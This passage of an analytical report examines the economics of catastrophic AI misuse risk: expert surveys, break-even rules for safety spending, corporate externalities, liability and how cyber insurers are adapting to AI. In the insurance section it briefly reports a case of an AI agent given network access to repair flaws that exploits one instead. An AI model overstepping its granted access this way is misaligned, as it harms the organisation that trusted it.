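A 21% chance over five years is about 4.6% a year. That is fifteen times the median that the Forecasting Research Institute's respondents gave for a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion of damage. Much of the gap may come from differences between the questions. The MIT survey's category also includes nuclear and autonomous weapons, so a war fought partly with AI-guided drones might count. It also covers all harm that involves AI, whereas the models by Righetti and by Halstead and Righetti are meant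 to exclude harm that would have happened anyway.

Survey results also depend on how researchers combine the answers. Saeri and colleagues report averages, while the GovAI surveys mostly report medians. If a fifth of a panel answered 80% and everyone else answered 6%, the average would be 21% but the median would be 6%. Saeri and colleagues say their experts disagreed sharply about how likely the catastrophic outcomes were.

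The format may also have raised the answers. People asked to divide 100 points among five levels tend to put something on each, and someone with no opinion might put 20 on every level, including catastrophe. That could help explain why the estimated chance of catastrophe was at least 5% for all 24 risks, from discrimination to environmental harm, even with mitigation. If the risks were independent, 24 chances of 5% would imply a 71% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the figures this way because catastrophes are likely to be correlated, but the result is high enough to raise doubts about the individual answers.

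Saeri and colleagues cite far lower probabilities from forecasting tournaments, 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for events that kill 800 million people rather than 1 million. Under a power law with α = 0.7, an event 800 times as large is about 108 times less likely, which would turn 21% into 0.19%. The survey and the tournaments could therefore be consistent if respondents were thinking mainly of deaths. If they were thinking of $100 billion cyberattacks, this comparison is of little use. Saeri and colleagues also say their results agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, but the question they cite uses a threshold of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion, which is very different from theirs.

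### Why rare forecasts are hard to check

Forecasts of catastrophes are much harder to check than weather forecasts. When a weather forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain on many days, anyone can see after a few months whether it rained on about a fifth of them. But a decade without a disaster is only weak evidence for an expert who puts the yearly chance at 0.1% over one who puts it at 1%. A disaster would be strong evidence for the second expert, but that evidence would come too late to help with prevention.

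One alternative is to trust superforecasters, who have done well on questions that were resolved sooner. Saeri and colleagues accept that their own experts may be less accurate at assigning probabilities. In *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), by Karger and colleagues, specialists gave about a 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century, while superforecasters gave about 0.4%. Months of debate did little to bring their estimates closer.

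Forecasters with a good record on ordinary questions may not do as well on extreme ones, where even a factor of ten is hard to judge. They have also been wrong about AI in both directions. They expected it to build software exploits later than it did and to help laboratory novices sooner than it did, so raising or lowering all their forecasts would not correct both errors.

### Estimating losses that have no record

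*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more systematic way to estimate the losses from AI disasters that have never happened. The method is based on an American programme for terrorism insurance. The US Treasury has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an invented car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning. The scenario specifies the street corner, the amount of explosive and the direction of the wind. These details let insurers work out which of their policies the bomb would affect, which they couldn't do for a vague "terrorist attack".

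Carpenter and colleagues would apply the same approach to AI, but would also ask for probabilities:

1. One team writes a detailed scenario, including a point at which a different decision would have prevented the disaster.
2. A separate group of underwriters, the people who assess risks for insurers, estimates how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost.
3. An agency multiplies the two estimates and adds the result to the expected losses from disasters already on record and from earlier scenarios.
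4. The agency publishes the scenario and the new total, and the process starts again.

For example, if underwriters estimated that a scenario had a 0.2% chance of happening each year and would cost $500 billion, it would add $1 billion to the expected annual loss. An analyst who looked only at past events would miss that amount, except to the extent that they had already thought of the danger. *Dark Speculation* uses a mathematical model to show that such an analyst underestimates both the average loss and how much losses vary from year to year.

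The most useful part of the proposal is that the underwriters who judge a scenario's probability did not write it. A vivid story makes an event feel likely, especially to the person who wrote it, so the underwriters can more easily say that the probability is close to zero. The method could therefore lower exaggerated fears as well as reveal neglected dangers. The turning point in each scenario also shows where a government or company could intervene.

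The more precisely a scenario describes an attack, the less likely that exact attack is. A bombing on one particular corner in Atlanta, for example, has almost no chance of happening. Underwriters therefore have to treat each scenario as representing a wider class of attacks. If two scenarios belong to overlapping classes, adding their losses counts some of the same risk twice.

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the underwriters have no real event to correct their mistakes. In their model, errors in the estimated losses cancel out on average, but a whole profession could easily be too anxious or too calm. People will also fail to imagine some disasters, and published scenarios might give attackers ideas.

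The model also assumes that the average loss is finite, so it sidesteps the problem that Cirillo and Taleb raise. Any limit on losses makes the average finite, but one extreme scenario can still outweigh all the others. A $20 trillion disaster with a yearly chance of 0.05% would add $10 billion to the average yearly loss, ten times as much as the $500 billion scenario adds.

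## How much a government should be willing to pay

To decide whether to fund a safety programme, a government needs to know whether the expected annual loss is large enough for the programme to pay for itself. A rough estimate of that loss is sometimes enough.

### The break-even rule

Suppose that a disaster would cause a loss L and has a yearly probability p, so the expected annual loss is p × L. A measure that removes a share r of the risk saves r × p × L a year on average. If it costs C a year, it is worth buying when the saving is at least as large as the cost:

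**r ≥ C / (p × L)**

The right-hand side is the *break-even risk reduction*. For a $1 trillion disaster with a 1% chance each year, p × L is $10 billion, so a measure that costs $2 billion a year must remove at least 20% of the risk to break even, by making the disaster less likely or less damaging. If many disasters are possible, p × L becomes the sum of their expected annual losses.

Righetti estimates that his AI scenario adds about $100 billion a year in biological risk. A programme that costs $10 billion a year and protects only against that added risk must remove at least 10% of it to justify its cost. Halstead and Righetti estimate that AI would add $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the risk from worms if it supplied the missing skill and anyone could use it. A programme that costs $1 billion a year must remove at least 10% of that added risk if the high estimate is right, and all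 of it if the low estimate is right.

People dispute both inputs, and other defensible choices change the answer a great deal:

| Added risk | Expected loss a year | Yearly cost of programme | Share it must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological, Righetti's median | $100 billion | $10 billion | 10% |
| Biological, rough mean instead of median | $440 billion | $10 billion | 2% |
| Biological, a tenth as many people willing to attack | $10 billion | $10 billion | All of it |
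| Biological, each death at the world average value | $8 billion | $10 billion | Can't break even |
| Biological, American deaths only, median | $4 billion | $10 billion | Can't break even |
| Biological, American deaths only, rough mean | $18 billion | $10 billion | 55% |
| Worms, top of the range | $10 billion | $1 billion | 10% |
| Worms, bottom of the range | $1 billion | $1 billion | All of it |
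| Worms, American share of the top | $2.6 billion | $1 billion | 38% |

The rows for American deaths apply to a government that counts only its own citizens. About 4% of the world's people are American, so about 500 of Righetti's 12,000 added deaths a year would be in the United States. Preventing all of them would be worth about $4 billion, so a $10 billion programme wouldn't be worth funding for those deaths alone, even if it removed the whole added risk. It could be worth funding if the government also counted illness and lost output. At the $26 million per death implied by Cutler and Summers' total for COVID-19, the American loss would be about $13 billion, and the programme would have to remove nearly 80% of the added risk to be worth $10 billion.

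Any other country that counted only its own people could reach the same conclusion, even though the programme might be well worth its cost to all the countries together.

The threshold is much lower for measures that also work against natural diseases. Fan and colleagues estimate that influenza pandemics cost the world about $570 billion a year on average. A $10 billion programme would need to prevent less than 2% of those losses to justify its cost, even if no one ever used AI to start an epidemic. The 10% threshold applies to measures such as safeguards on AI models, which don't reduce losses from influenza.

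### Preparedness as insurance

Economists were already weighing bioterrorism in this way in the 1990s. In *The economic impact of a bioterrorist attack*, Kaufmann, Meltzer and Schmid (1997) estimated for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention what an attack would cost if it exposed 100,000 people in a suburb to one of three kinds of bacteria. The worst was anthrax, which without preventive treatment would kill 32,875 people and cost up to $26.2 billion.

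"The Economic Impact of a Bioterrorist Attack" compares preparedness to an insurance policy. The fair yearly premium is the reduction in the probability of an attack multiplied by the loss that preparation could avoid. Its example assumes a 1% chance of an attack each year. If the authorities cut that to 0.1% but took six days to begin treatment, the premium could be as low as $3.2 million a year. If they cut it to 0.001% and began treatment the same day, it could be as high as $223.5 million.

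Kaufmann and colleagues concluded that most of the money should go towards a fast response, because speed raised the premium far more than further cuts in probability did. But that conclusion partly reflects their formula, in which the benefit of prevention includes only the losses that treatment could have avoided. Preventing an attack would save the full $26.2 billion. Cutting the yearly chance of an attack from 1% to 0.1% is therefore worth about $236 million a year if there is no treatment programme, but only about $34 million a year if same-day treatment would already save $22.4 billion per attack.

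"The Economic Impact of a Bioterrorist Attack" (1997) valued each death at the victim's lost earnings, about $790,000. The Department of Transportation currently uses $14.2 million per death prevented. At that value, the roughly 33,000 deaths in the paper's anthrax scenario would alone cost about $470 billion, and if the attack had a 1% chance of happening each year, preventing those deaths would justify spending up to $4.7 billion a year.

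A premium measures the value of readiness but does not include the cost of achieving it. In *Biologic terrorism*, a commentary published with the study, Russell (1997) warned that the readiness the study assumed would require "a major national effort".

### The case for spending far more

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis to much larger disasters, those that kill at least 5 billion people. Many arguments for preventing such disasters come from longtermists, who are particularly concerned with humanity's long-term future and often count the huge number of future people who would never live if humanity died out. Shulman and Thornley think a democratic government can't base its policy on those future people, because doing so would justify extreme sacrifices now for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction.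 They argue that the interests of people alive today are enough to justify paying for prevention.

Their probabilities come mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord. Over the next century, he gives a 10% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe (one that destroys humanity's long-term potential), a 3% chance that an engineered pandemic does, and a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk stays constant. Any of them would kill at least 5 billion of at most 9 billion people, so an American has about a 1% chance of dying this way in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

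They propose a programme that includes vaccines, early detection of new diseases, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research, and expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. The listed costs total $320 billion, about 94% of it for biological risks. They allocate $10 billion to AI, although Ord considers it a larger danger than biological or nuclear threats.

Their cautious calculation of the benefit has four steps:

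1. The programme lowers the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points, which lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 points.
2. Among 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the government pays everything at the start and the benefit arrives only after ten years, a discount rate of 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion.

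The benefit is 1.6 times the cost. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost. The programme would cost about $1,200 per American over the decade, so limits on what people can afford to pay for a large risk reduction hardly matter.

Even on the cautious assumptions, the programme breaks even if it removes 0.062 percentage points of risk, about one-thirtieth of the assumed total. The assumed probabilities could therefore be several times too high and the programme would still break even, as long as it removed a larger share of the smaller risk.

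The risk estimates could also be too high by more than that. Ord reached his figure for AI by multiplying two judgements, a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20% chance that it leads to catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative and acknowledge that the danger may be lower this decade than later. The nuclear figure assumes that a full-scale war would kill 5 billion people, mostly through famine after smoke blocks the sun, but some researchers doubt that the effect on the climate would be so severe. The superforecasters gave AI a 0.4% chance of causing extinction this century, which implies about 0.05% per decade. Even though extinction would kill every American rather than five in nine, a $400 billion programme against that risk alone would have to remove about two-thirds of it to break even on the cautious assumptions. With $11.8 million per life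 and a 3% discount rate, it would have to remove just over a quarter.

The weakest step is the claim that the programme would reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a vast number of worlds that match what we know about ours, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They don't derive this from evidence about what each measure achieves, though it may well be true.

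Shulman and Thornley's argument for the biological measures is stronger because it doesn't depend on unprecedented disasters. If a pandemic like COVID-19 costs the United States $16 trillion, lowering its yearly chance by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures would cost. Such a pandemic has happened about once a century, so the measures would have to remove a fifth of the risk. If Madhav and colleagues are right that the chance is 2% to 3% a year, removing a tenth or less would be enough. Shulman and Thornley consider a fifth "easily achievable", which seems optimistic, but at least the frequency of pandemics can be estimated from past ones.

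Their main calculation counts only American lives. A programme that cost $1 trillion for the same 0.1 points would fail their cautious test for the United States alone, but could pass easily if other countries shared the cost. They also suggest that cost-benefit analysis should include what citizens would pay to uphold their moral commitments. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year to help humanity survive in the long term, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors could rebuild after a catastrophe. By the same reasoning, a government could count foreign lives to the extent that its voters care about them.

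### From a 1% risk to a share of GDP

Jones considers existential risk from AI, including the possibility that people lose control of AI systems altogether. This is a much broader category than cyber and biological misuse, so a government can't use his results to decide how much to spend on preventing misuse.

He starts from a 1% chance that everyone dies. At $10 million per life, removing it is worth:

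**1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person**

Avoiding the whole risk is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of American GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over ten to twenty years, that is between 6% and 12% of GDP a year. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP through reduced economic activity during COVID-19, when the risk of death was about 0.3%.

These percentages are the most that society should pay to remove the whole risk. How much it should actually spend depends on what the money achieves. In the March 2025 draft of the paper, Jones gives this condition for the best share of income to spend, s:

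**s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life**

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, so $10 million is about 180 years of an average American's consumption. If effectiveness is 0.01 and the risk is 1%, the product of effectiveness, risk and the value of life is 1.8%, so he suggests that spending at least 1.8% of GDP a year could be justified.

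In his fuller model, Jones assumes that spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If only a fifth of the risk is removable, the best share falls to 5.9%. If the initial risk is 0.1%, the best amount is zero. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varying assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, mostly because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

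These shares look too high, even on his own assumptions. Spending 15.8% a year for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person, but the third of a percentage point of risk it removes is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The gap seems to come from mismatched units. People pay the share s in each of the ten years but get the reduction in risk only once, so the value of life should be measured in ten-year periods of consumption (18) rather than in years (180). With that correction, 1.8% becomes 0.18%.

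The fuller model's main case then no longer justifies any spending. In that case, spending a year of American GDP, about $28 trillion, would remove 0.25 percentage points of risk and save about 825,000 lives on average, worth about $8 trillion.

But spending can still be justified, because the main case also rests on a very pessimistic assumption about what money can achieve. In that case, lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points would cost about $9 trillion, more than 20 times Shulman and Thornley's estimate. If spending worked as well as they suppose, the corrected model would justify spending a little over 1% of GDP a year for ten years, which is close to Jones's conclusion that at least 1% is usually worthwhile. So the disagreement about how well safety spending works matters at least as much as the disagreement about the size of the risk, and there is far less published evidence on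 it.

The amounts for misuse are much smaller. Righetti's scenario adds about 1.5 in a million to each American's yearly risk of death. At $10 million per life, removing that added risk is worth $15 per American per year, or less than 0.02% of GDP.

### Why several catastrophes can't be judged one at a time

*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that when a government faces many possible disasters, funding every prevention programme whose benefit exceeds its cost can be a mistake if the programmes are large compared with the economy.

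In one of their examples, each of two disasters will halve later consumption unless the government prevents it. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, now and later. While both disasters threaten, people would give up 40% to prevent either, so each project passes the usual test. But once one disaster has been prevented, people expect to be richer later, and losing half of a larger income hurts less. They would then give up only 33% of their remaining consumption to prevent the other, less than the 35% it costs. The best policy is to prevent exactly one, although preventing both is still better than preventing neither.

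A government that funds the most valuable project first and then works down the list can end up with the wrong set of projects. Martin and Pindyck give an example with three disasters in which preventing the first is the best single project, but the best policy is to prevent only the other two.

They also apply the method to seven real dangers, using figures they call speculative. They assume a 4% yearly chance of a bioterrorist attack that lowers consumption by 3%, and that preventing such attacks altogether would cost 3% of consumption. If people are strongly averse to large losses, they would pay about 8% of consumption to prevent the attacks, but the best policy is still to concentrate on deadlier risks such as pandemics and leave bioterrorism out. If people are less averse to large losses, the best policy includes preventing bioterrorism. These figures assume that a biological attack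 would kill few people, so they don't cover the contagious attacks that Righetti models.

This matters little for a single $10 billion programme, which costs the United States about 0.04% of GDP, so the break-even rule is fine there. But Martin and Pindyck warn that many small projects can add up to a large one. At the levels of spending in Jones's model, governments would have to weigh AI against every other major danger.

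### Diminishing returns

Measures against the same danger can reduce each other's value. Shulman and Thornley imagine a 10% chance this decade that an engineered disease infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, for a combined risk of 1%. Safer research practices would halve the first chance, and an early detection system would halve the second. Either measure alone removes 0.5 percentage points of risk, but adding the other removes only 0.25 more.

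The break-even calculation should therefore use the risk that remains after other measures. If existing programmes had already removed half of the $100 billion in added biological risk, a new $10 billion programme would have to remove 20% of the remaining $50 billion to break even.

The same test applies to each part of a programme. Suppose that spending $10 billion a year removes 12% of the $100 billion. The programme as a whole passes the test because it saves $12 billion. But if the first $5 billion removes 10% and the second $5 billion only 2%, the second half costs $5 billion and saves $2 billion, so the government should cut it.

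Shulman and Thornley think the United States is far from that point. It spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, and they say that funding to prevent pandemics has not increased much since. They also argue that longtermists should be content with ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because it already justifies the most effective ways to prevent extinction. Given diminishing returns, the additional measures that only a longtermist would fund would add relatively little safety.

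### What a later benefit is worth

Discounting affects the break-even rule mainly when a government pays now for protection in later years. Economists count later benefits less mainly because money spent now could earn a return elsewhere and because people prefer to have good things sooner. Martin and Pindyck note that some economists reject the second reason on ethical grounds.

American agencies use discount rates between 2% and 7%. In the calculation by Shulman and Thornley, lowering the rate from 7% to 3% raises the benefit from $646 billion to about $945 billion. The effect is larger over longer periods. Kaufmann and colleagues put an average person's future earnings at $1.69 million without discounting and $544,000 at a rate of 5%.

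For AI risks, how long a measure stays useful may matter more than the discount rate. Suppose a $10 billion vaccine factory lowers expected losses by $1 billion a year. If it stays useful for twenty years, the benefit is worth $14.9 billion at a 3% discount rate and $10.6 billion at 7%, so the factory is worth building at either rate. If new technology makes it obsolete after ten years, the benefit is worth only $8.5 billion at 3% and $7 billion at 7%, which is less than the factory costs. Factories that can switch to new vaccines are more likely to stay useful than defences against one AI model's known abilities.

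### Acting now or waiting for evidence

Since the estimates are so uncertain, a government might prefer to wait until it knows more. Whether waiting is wise depends on how soon the evidence will arrive and whether the government can undo its decision.

Suppose there is an even chance that a danger is real, and that a $10 billion stockpile would prevent $2.5 billion of losses a year for the next ten years if it is, and nothing if it isn't. Without discounting, buying the stockpile now gains $2.5 billion on average (half of $25 billion, minus the $10 billion cost). If a study will show in a year whether the danger is real, waiting is better. Half the time the government will learn that it doesn't need the stockpile, and otherwise it will buy one and get nine years of protection, for an average gain of $6.25 billion. But if the study takes five years, waiting gains only $1.25 billion on average,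 and the government should buy now.

In this example, the study that produces results within a year is worth up to $3.75 billion, far more than most research costs. Real studies can change people's minds. After the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large outbreak by a third. But a government may never be certain how many people would attempt an attack, so waiting for certainty could delay its decision indefinitely.

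Waiting also has less value when a government can stop paying. If it could rent the same protection for $1 billion a year and cancel at any time, it should start immediately, because the first year alone would prevent $1.25 billion of losses on average. Some protection can't start quickly, though. For example, a factory that takes three years to build can't help in an epidemic that starts next month.

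The argument for delaying protection can also apply to the technology itself. Jones cites Acemoglu and Lensman, who found that it can be best to delay adopting a transformative technology when its harms are irreversible. A company can relax restrictions on access to a model later, but it can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

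## Why companies spend less than society would want

A company deciding how much to spend on protection usually counts only the losses it will bear itself, while a government can weigh the cost against the losses of everybody it protects. If hackers shut down a payroll provider, thousands of people may go unpaid, but the provider only pays for repairs and fines and loses some of its customers. The remaining losses are an *externality*, a cost that falls on people other than the one who decides.

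### How much security is worth buying

The standard model of a company's choice comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. A company can spend an amount z on extra security. S(z) is the chance that an attack then succeeds, and L is the damage from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that somebody attacks. The company chooses z to minimise its total cost:

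**total cost = z + S(z) × L**

Each extra dollar spent on security reduces the company's expected loss, but by less than the dollar before it. The company should stop when another dollar would reduce that loss by only a dollar.

Where that point lies depends on how quickly the returns diminish. Gordon and Loeb studied two families of curves, one of which is:

**S(z) = v / (αz + 1)^β**

Here v is the chance that an attack succeeds without the extra security, and α and β measure how well the spending works. For both families, the best amount to spend is always less than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss without the extra security.

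Suppose a company expects to lose $4 million a year to attacks, and spending z million dollars on security divides this loss by 1 + z (the case where α and β are both 1). The same attacks also cost other people $12 million a year, and the company's security spending reduces their losses in the same proportion.

| Spending | Company's remaining loss | Total cost to the company | Everyone's remaining loss | Total cost to everyone |
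|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $4 million | $4 million | $16 million | $16 million |
| $1 million | $2 million | **$3 million** | $8 million | $9 million |
| $2 million | $1.3 million | $3.3 million | $5.3 million | $7.3 million |
| $3 million | $1 million | $4 million | $4 million | **$7 million** |
| $4 million | $0.8 million | $4.8 million | $3.2 million | $7.2 million |

The company does best by spending $1 million, a quarter of its own expected loss, but society would be better off if it spent $3 million. The extra $2 million would leave the company $1 million a year worse off and save other people $3 million.

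The socially best amount, $3 million, is 75% of the company's own expected loss, far above the 37% limit, but only 19% of everyone's combined expected loss. A manager who applies the 37% rule to the company's own losses can therefore spend much too little. Society can also ask for too much, since spending $4 million would be worse for everyone together than spending $3 million.

External losses of this size are realistic. Crosignani and colleagues estimate that NotPetya cost businesses further down the supply chain about four times as much as it cost the firms it hit directly. At that ratio, the best amount to spend in the example would be about $3.5 million.

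With Gordon and Loeb's other family of curves, S(z) = v^(αz + 1), very weak systems can be so expensive to protect that a company does best by spending nothing. Suppose that an attack comes every year, succeeds 80% of the time and costs the company $400,000 when it does. With the value of α from one of their examples, the company shouldn't spend anything on extra security. But if each successful attack also cost other people $800,000, the best amount for society would be about $340,000. The externality can therefore matter most at the companies with the worst security.

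The 37% limit doesn't hold for every curve. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* gives one that meets Gordon and Loeb's conditions but puts the best spending at nearly 50% of the expected loss. Under slightly looser conditions, the best spending can approach 100% if a fixed sum removes the danger completely and each dollar up to that sum works almost equally well. If $3.9 million of equipment removed the whole $4 million loss, with each dollar removing an equal share, the company should buy all of it.

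Some security spending also harms other people, because it sends attackers to a neighbour with weaker defences. *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance* (Farrow and Szanton, 2016) extended the model to include these diverted attacks. Companies may spend too much on such defences, so a government should favour measures that stop attacks from spreading, such as patching the flaws that worms use.

### Developers, rivals and bankruptcy

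The gap between private and social losses is probably wider for AI developers than for companies that run vulnerable systems. A hacked company suffers some of the damage itself, whereas the victims of a misused model may have no connection with its developer. If a developer expected to bear only $1 million of the $16 million loss in the example, it would spend nothing on extra safeguards, because the first $1 million of spending would save it only $500,000.

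Developers do spend money on safeguards because they worry about their reputations, lawsuits and new regulations, and some of their managers presumably care about the victims. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that, according to insurers specialising in AI, the biggest developers face potential liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. Those insurers have an interest in high estimates, but even a much smaller liability would give developers a reason to be careful.

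Competition gives companies less reason to spend on safeguards. Suppose that two developers could each adopt a safeguard that costs $1 billion a year and prevents $3 billion of harm to the public. The safeguard sometimes blocks legitimate requests, so a developer that adopts it alone also loses $2 billion of profit to its rival, for a total cost of $3 billion. If both adopt it, neither loses customers to the other, and each pays only $1 billion. A rule that binds both can therefore cost each company much less than a voluntary promise. The rule works less well if customers can switch to a foreign developer or an open-weight model that it doesn't cover.

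*Limited liability* also weakens the incentive to prevent the largest disasters, because shareholders can lose what they invested in a company, but victims can't normally claim the shareholders' other property. A company with $10 billion of assets might have a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm would be $1 billion a year, but the owners would expect to lose only $100 million. A safeguard that costs $200 million a year and halves the chance would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year, but it would save the owners only $50 million.

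The owners have even less reason to make the disaster smaller. Reducing the harm from $100 billion to $20 billion would save society $800 million a year on average, but the company would go bankrupt either way. At the American value of a life that Righetti uses, the 2.5 million deaths in his average modelled epidemic would cost about $21 trillion, more than any company is worth.

Gordon and Loeb say their model isn't meant for catastrophic losses, partly because it assumes a company cares only about its average loss. Managers who fear losing their jobs may spend more than the average loss justifies, but their fear stops growing once the loss is large enough to destroy the company.

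### What liability can do

If victims could always recover their full losses, the company in the table would face the whole $16 million and choose to spend $3 million. A negligence rule can achieve the same result. It makes a company pay for other people's losses only if the company took less care than a court considers reasonable. If the court expects $3 million of security, complying costs the company $4 million, including its own remaining losses. If it spent less, it would be liable for everyone's losses, and its total cost would exceed $7 million.

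Both rules require victims to find out who harmed them and prove it. Under full liability, if victims recovered only half their losses on average, the company would spend about $2.2 million rather than $3 million. Victims of many small frauds may recover much less than half, because suing costs more than each of them lost. A negligence rule also requires the court to know what counts as good security, which is difficult when models change every few months.

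Lawsuits over AI are increasing quickly, but they offer little evidence about catastrophic misuse. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) cites a study by the insurance broker Gallagher that found 137% more AI-related lawsuits in 2025 than in 2024. Patent and copyright claims made up about 23% of the cases. The article reports that most AI litigation so far concerns areas like intellectual property, privacy, discrimination and misleading statements to investors. A developer could respond to all of those cases without making its model any harder to use for a cyberattack.

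### Insurance and the size of the market

A law could require companies to insure against the harm they might cause. Victims could then claim from the insurer if the company went bankrupt, and insurers could charge careful companies less. A company with poor security would then pay some of the cost every year, rather than only after a disaster. Without such a discount, insurance could make companies less careful, because the insurer would pay for the harm they cause.

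The cyber insurance market is small for this task. Munich Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), estimates in its *Global Cyber Risk and Insurance Survey 2026* (2026) that companies paid nearly $15 billion for cyber insurance in 2025, and projects about $28 billion in 2030. Its rival Swiss Re projects slower growth. Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* forecasts $16.4 billion for 2026 and $17.1 billion for 2027, and reports that growth has been about 5% a year. At that rate, the market would reach only about $20 billion in 2030.

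A loss as large as NotPetya's, about $10 billion, would equal two-thirds of the cyber insurance premiums collected in 2025. The worst version of the Lloyd's worm scenario, at $193 billion, would equal 13 years of premiums, and the payments attack, at $3.5 trillion, would equal more than 230 years. Insurers can pay out more than a year's premiums because they also hold capital, but their policies cover only some of the losses. In 2023 the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter estimated that a 1-in-200-year cyber event would cost insurers between $15.6 billion and $33.4 billion, according to Carrier Management (2023). The top of that range is about 1% of the loss in the payments scenario. Lloyd's said that insurance would cover only a small part of that loss, according to Insurance Journal's *Major Cyber Attack Could Cost Global Economy $3.5 Trillion* (2023).

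Many companies have no cyber insurance. Swiss Re estimates that 60–70% of large companies buy it, compared with 10–20% of small and medium-sized ones and 5–10% of the very smallest. Large American companies buy cover for about $120 million on average, and about ten losses a year exceed that amount. By comparison, insurance covered 48% of the $224 billion that natural disasters cost in 2025, according to Munich Re's *Cyber insurance* (2026). These figures all come from companies that sell cyber insurance or reinsurance and so benefit when customers feel underinsured.

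Even a fairly ordinary bad year might cause some insurers to withdraw from cyber insurance. Howden Re's *Cygenesis* (2026) argues that losses comparable to a moderate hurricane year, such as 2008, would raise prices sharply, and that larger losses could disrupt the whole market. The ten largest reinsurers provide about 87% of cyber reinsurance, so if one or two of them withdrew, many insurers could be left without reinsurance. Howden Re is a broker and draws its comparison from property insurance, which has a much longer record of disasters.

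Premiums are also currently a poor guide to the danger. Swiss Re reports that prices fell by about 13% in 2025 and another 5% in 2026, the fourth yearly fall in a row, although AI systems became much better at hacking over the same period. Howden Re attributes the falling prices mainly to competition, because insurers prepared for more customers than arrived. Premiums that fall for this reason don't warn companies that their risk has grown.

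AI developers may be unable to buy enough insurance at any price. Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times. The head of Testudo, an AI insurer, says that developers would happily buy billions of dollars of cover, but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". A law that required billions in cover today would therefore amount to a ban. A law that required only $50 million would be easier to meet, but the insurer would lose the same $50 million whether a disaster cost $50 million or $100 billion, so it would have much more reason to check for common failures than for catastrophic ones.

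### What insurers did about AI in 2025 and 2026

Many older insurance policies don't mention AI, so they may cover losses from it by default. Insurers call this "silent" cover. In 2025 the insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" exclusion for three kinds of policy, including those that protect directors from lawsuits. It removes cover for a wide range of claims involving the use or development of AI.

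Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published three exclusions for generative AI. They took effect in January 2026, according to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. Insurers can add them to general liability policies, which pay when a business injures someone or damages property. The broadest excludes injury and property damage arising out of generative AI, while the narrowest excludes only harms such as defamation.

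By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions with regulators across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. That is about 48 per state, and the total probably counts many insurers several times. Filing an exclusion also doesn't require an insurer to use it. In July 2026 Verisk still didn't know how many insurers had used one, and a lawyer interviewed by Insurance Journal thought that some would hold back to avoid losing customers.

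Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* reported in August 2026 that most cyber insurers, by contrast, were clarifying how their existing wording applies to AI rather than excluding AI-related losses. QBE, for example, still covers ordinary cyber incidents caused by AI. Some insurers were discussing exclusions for events in which a single AI model causes losses at many organisations at once. Insurers find these losses the hardest to bear, and they are also the losses society most needs someone to pay for.

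The new wording may leave gaps. Cyber policies typically cover non-physical damage. If an AI-assisted attack on a hospital's supplier led to deaths, the supplier's cyber policy might therefore not cover them, and its general liability policy might exclude AI. Reuters describes another difficult case, in which a company gives an AI agent access to its network to repair flaws and the agent exploits one instead. The company suffers a loss, but there is no hacker and perhaps no unauthorised access.

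Other insurers saw an opportunity to sell AI coverage. Cowbell plans to offer small and medium-sized American businesses a separate AI liability policy from January 1, 2027, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. The policy would cover cases where an AI system exceeds its authority or exposes data.

Insurance exclusions for AI-related losses could make companies that use AI more careful, since they can no longer pass those losses to an insurer. But victims are then less likely to be compensated if the company has few assets. Which effect is larger depends on how much the company has to lose.

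### When the government pays for the worst losses

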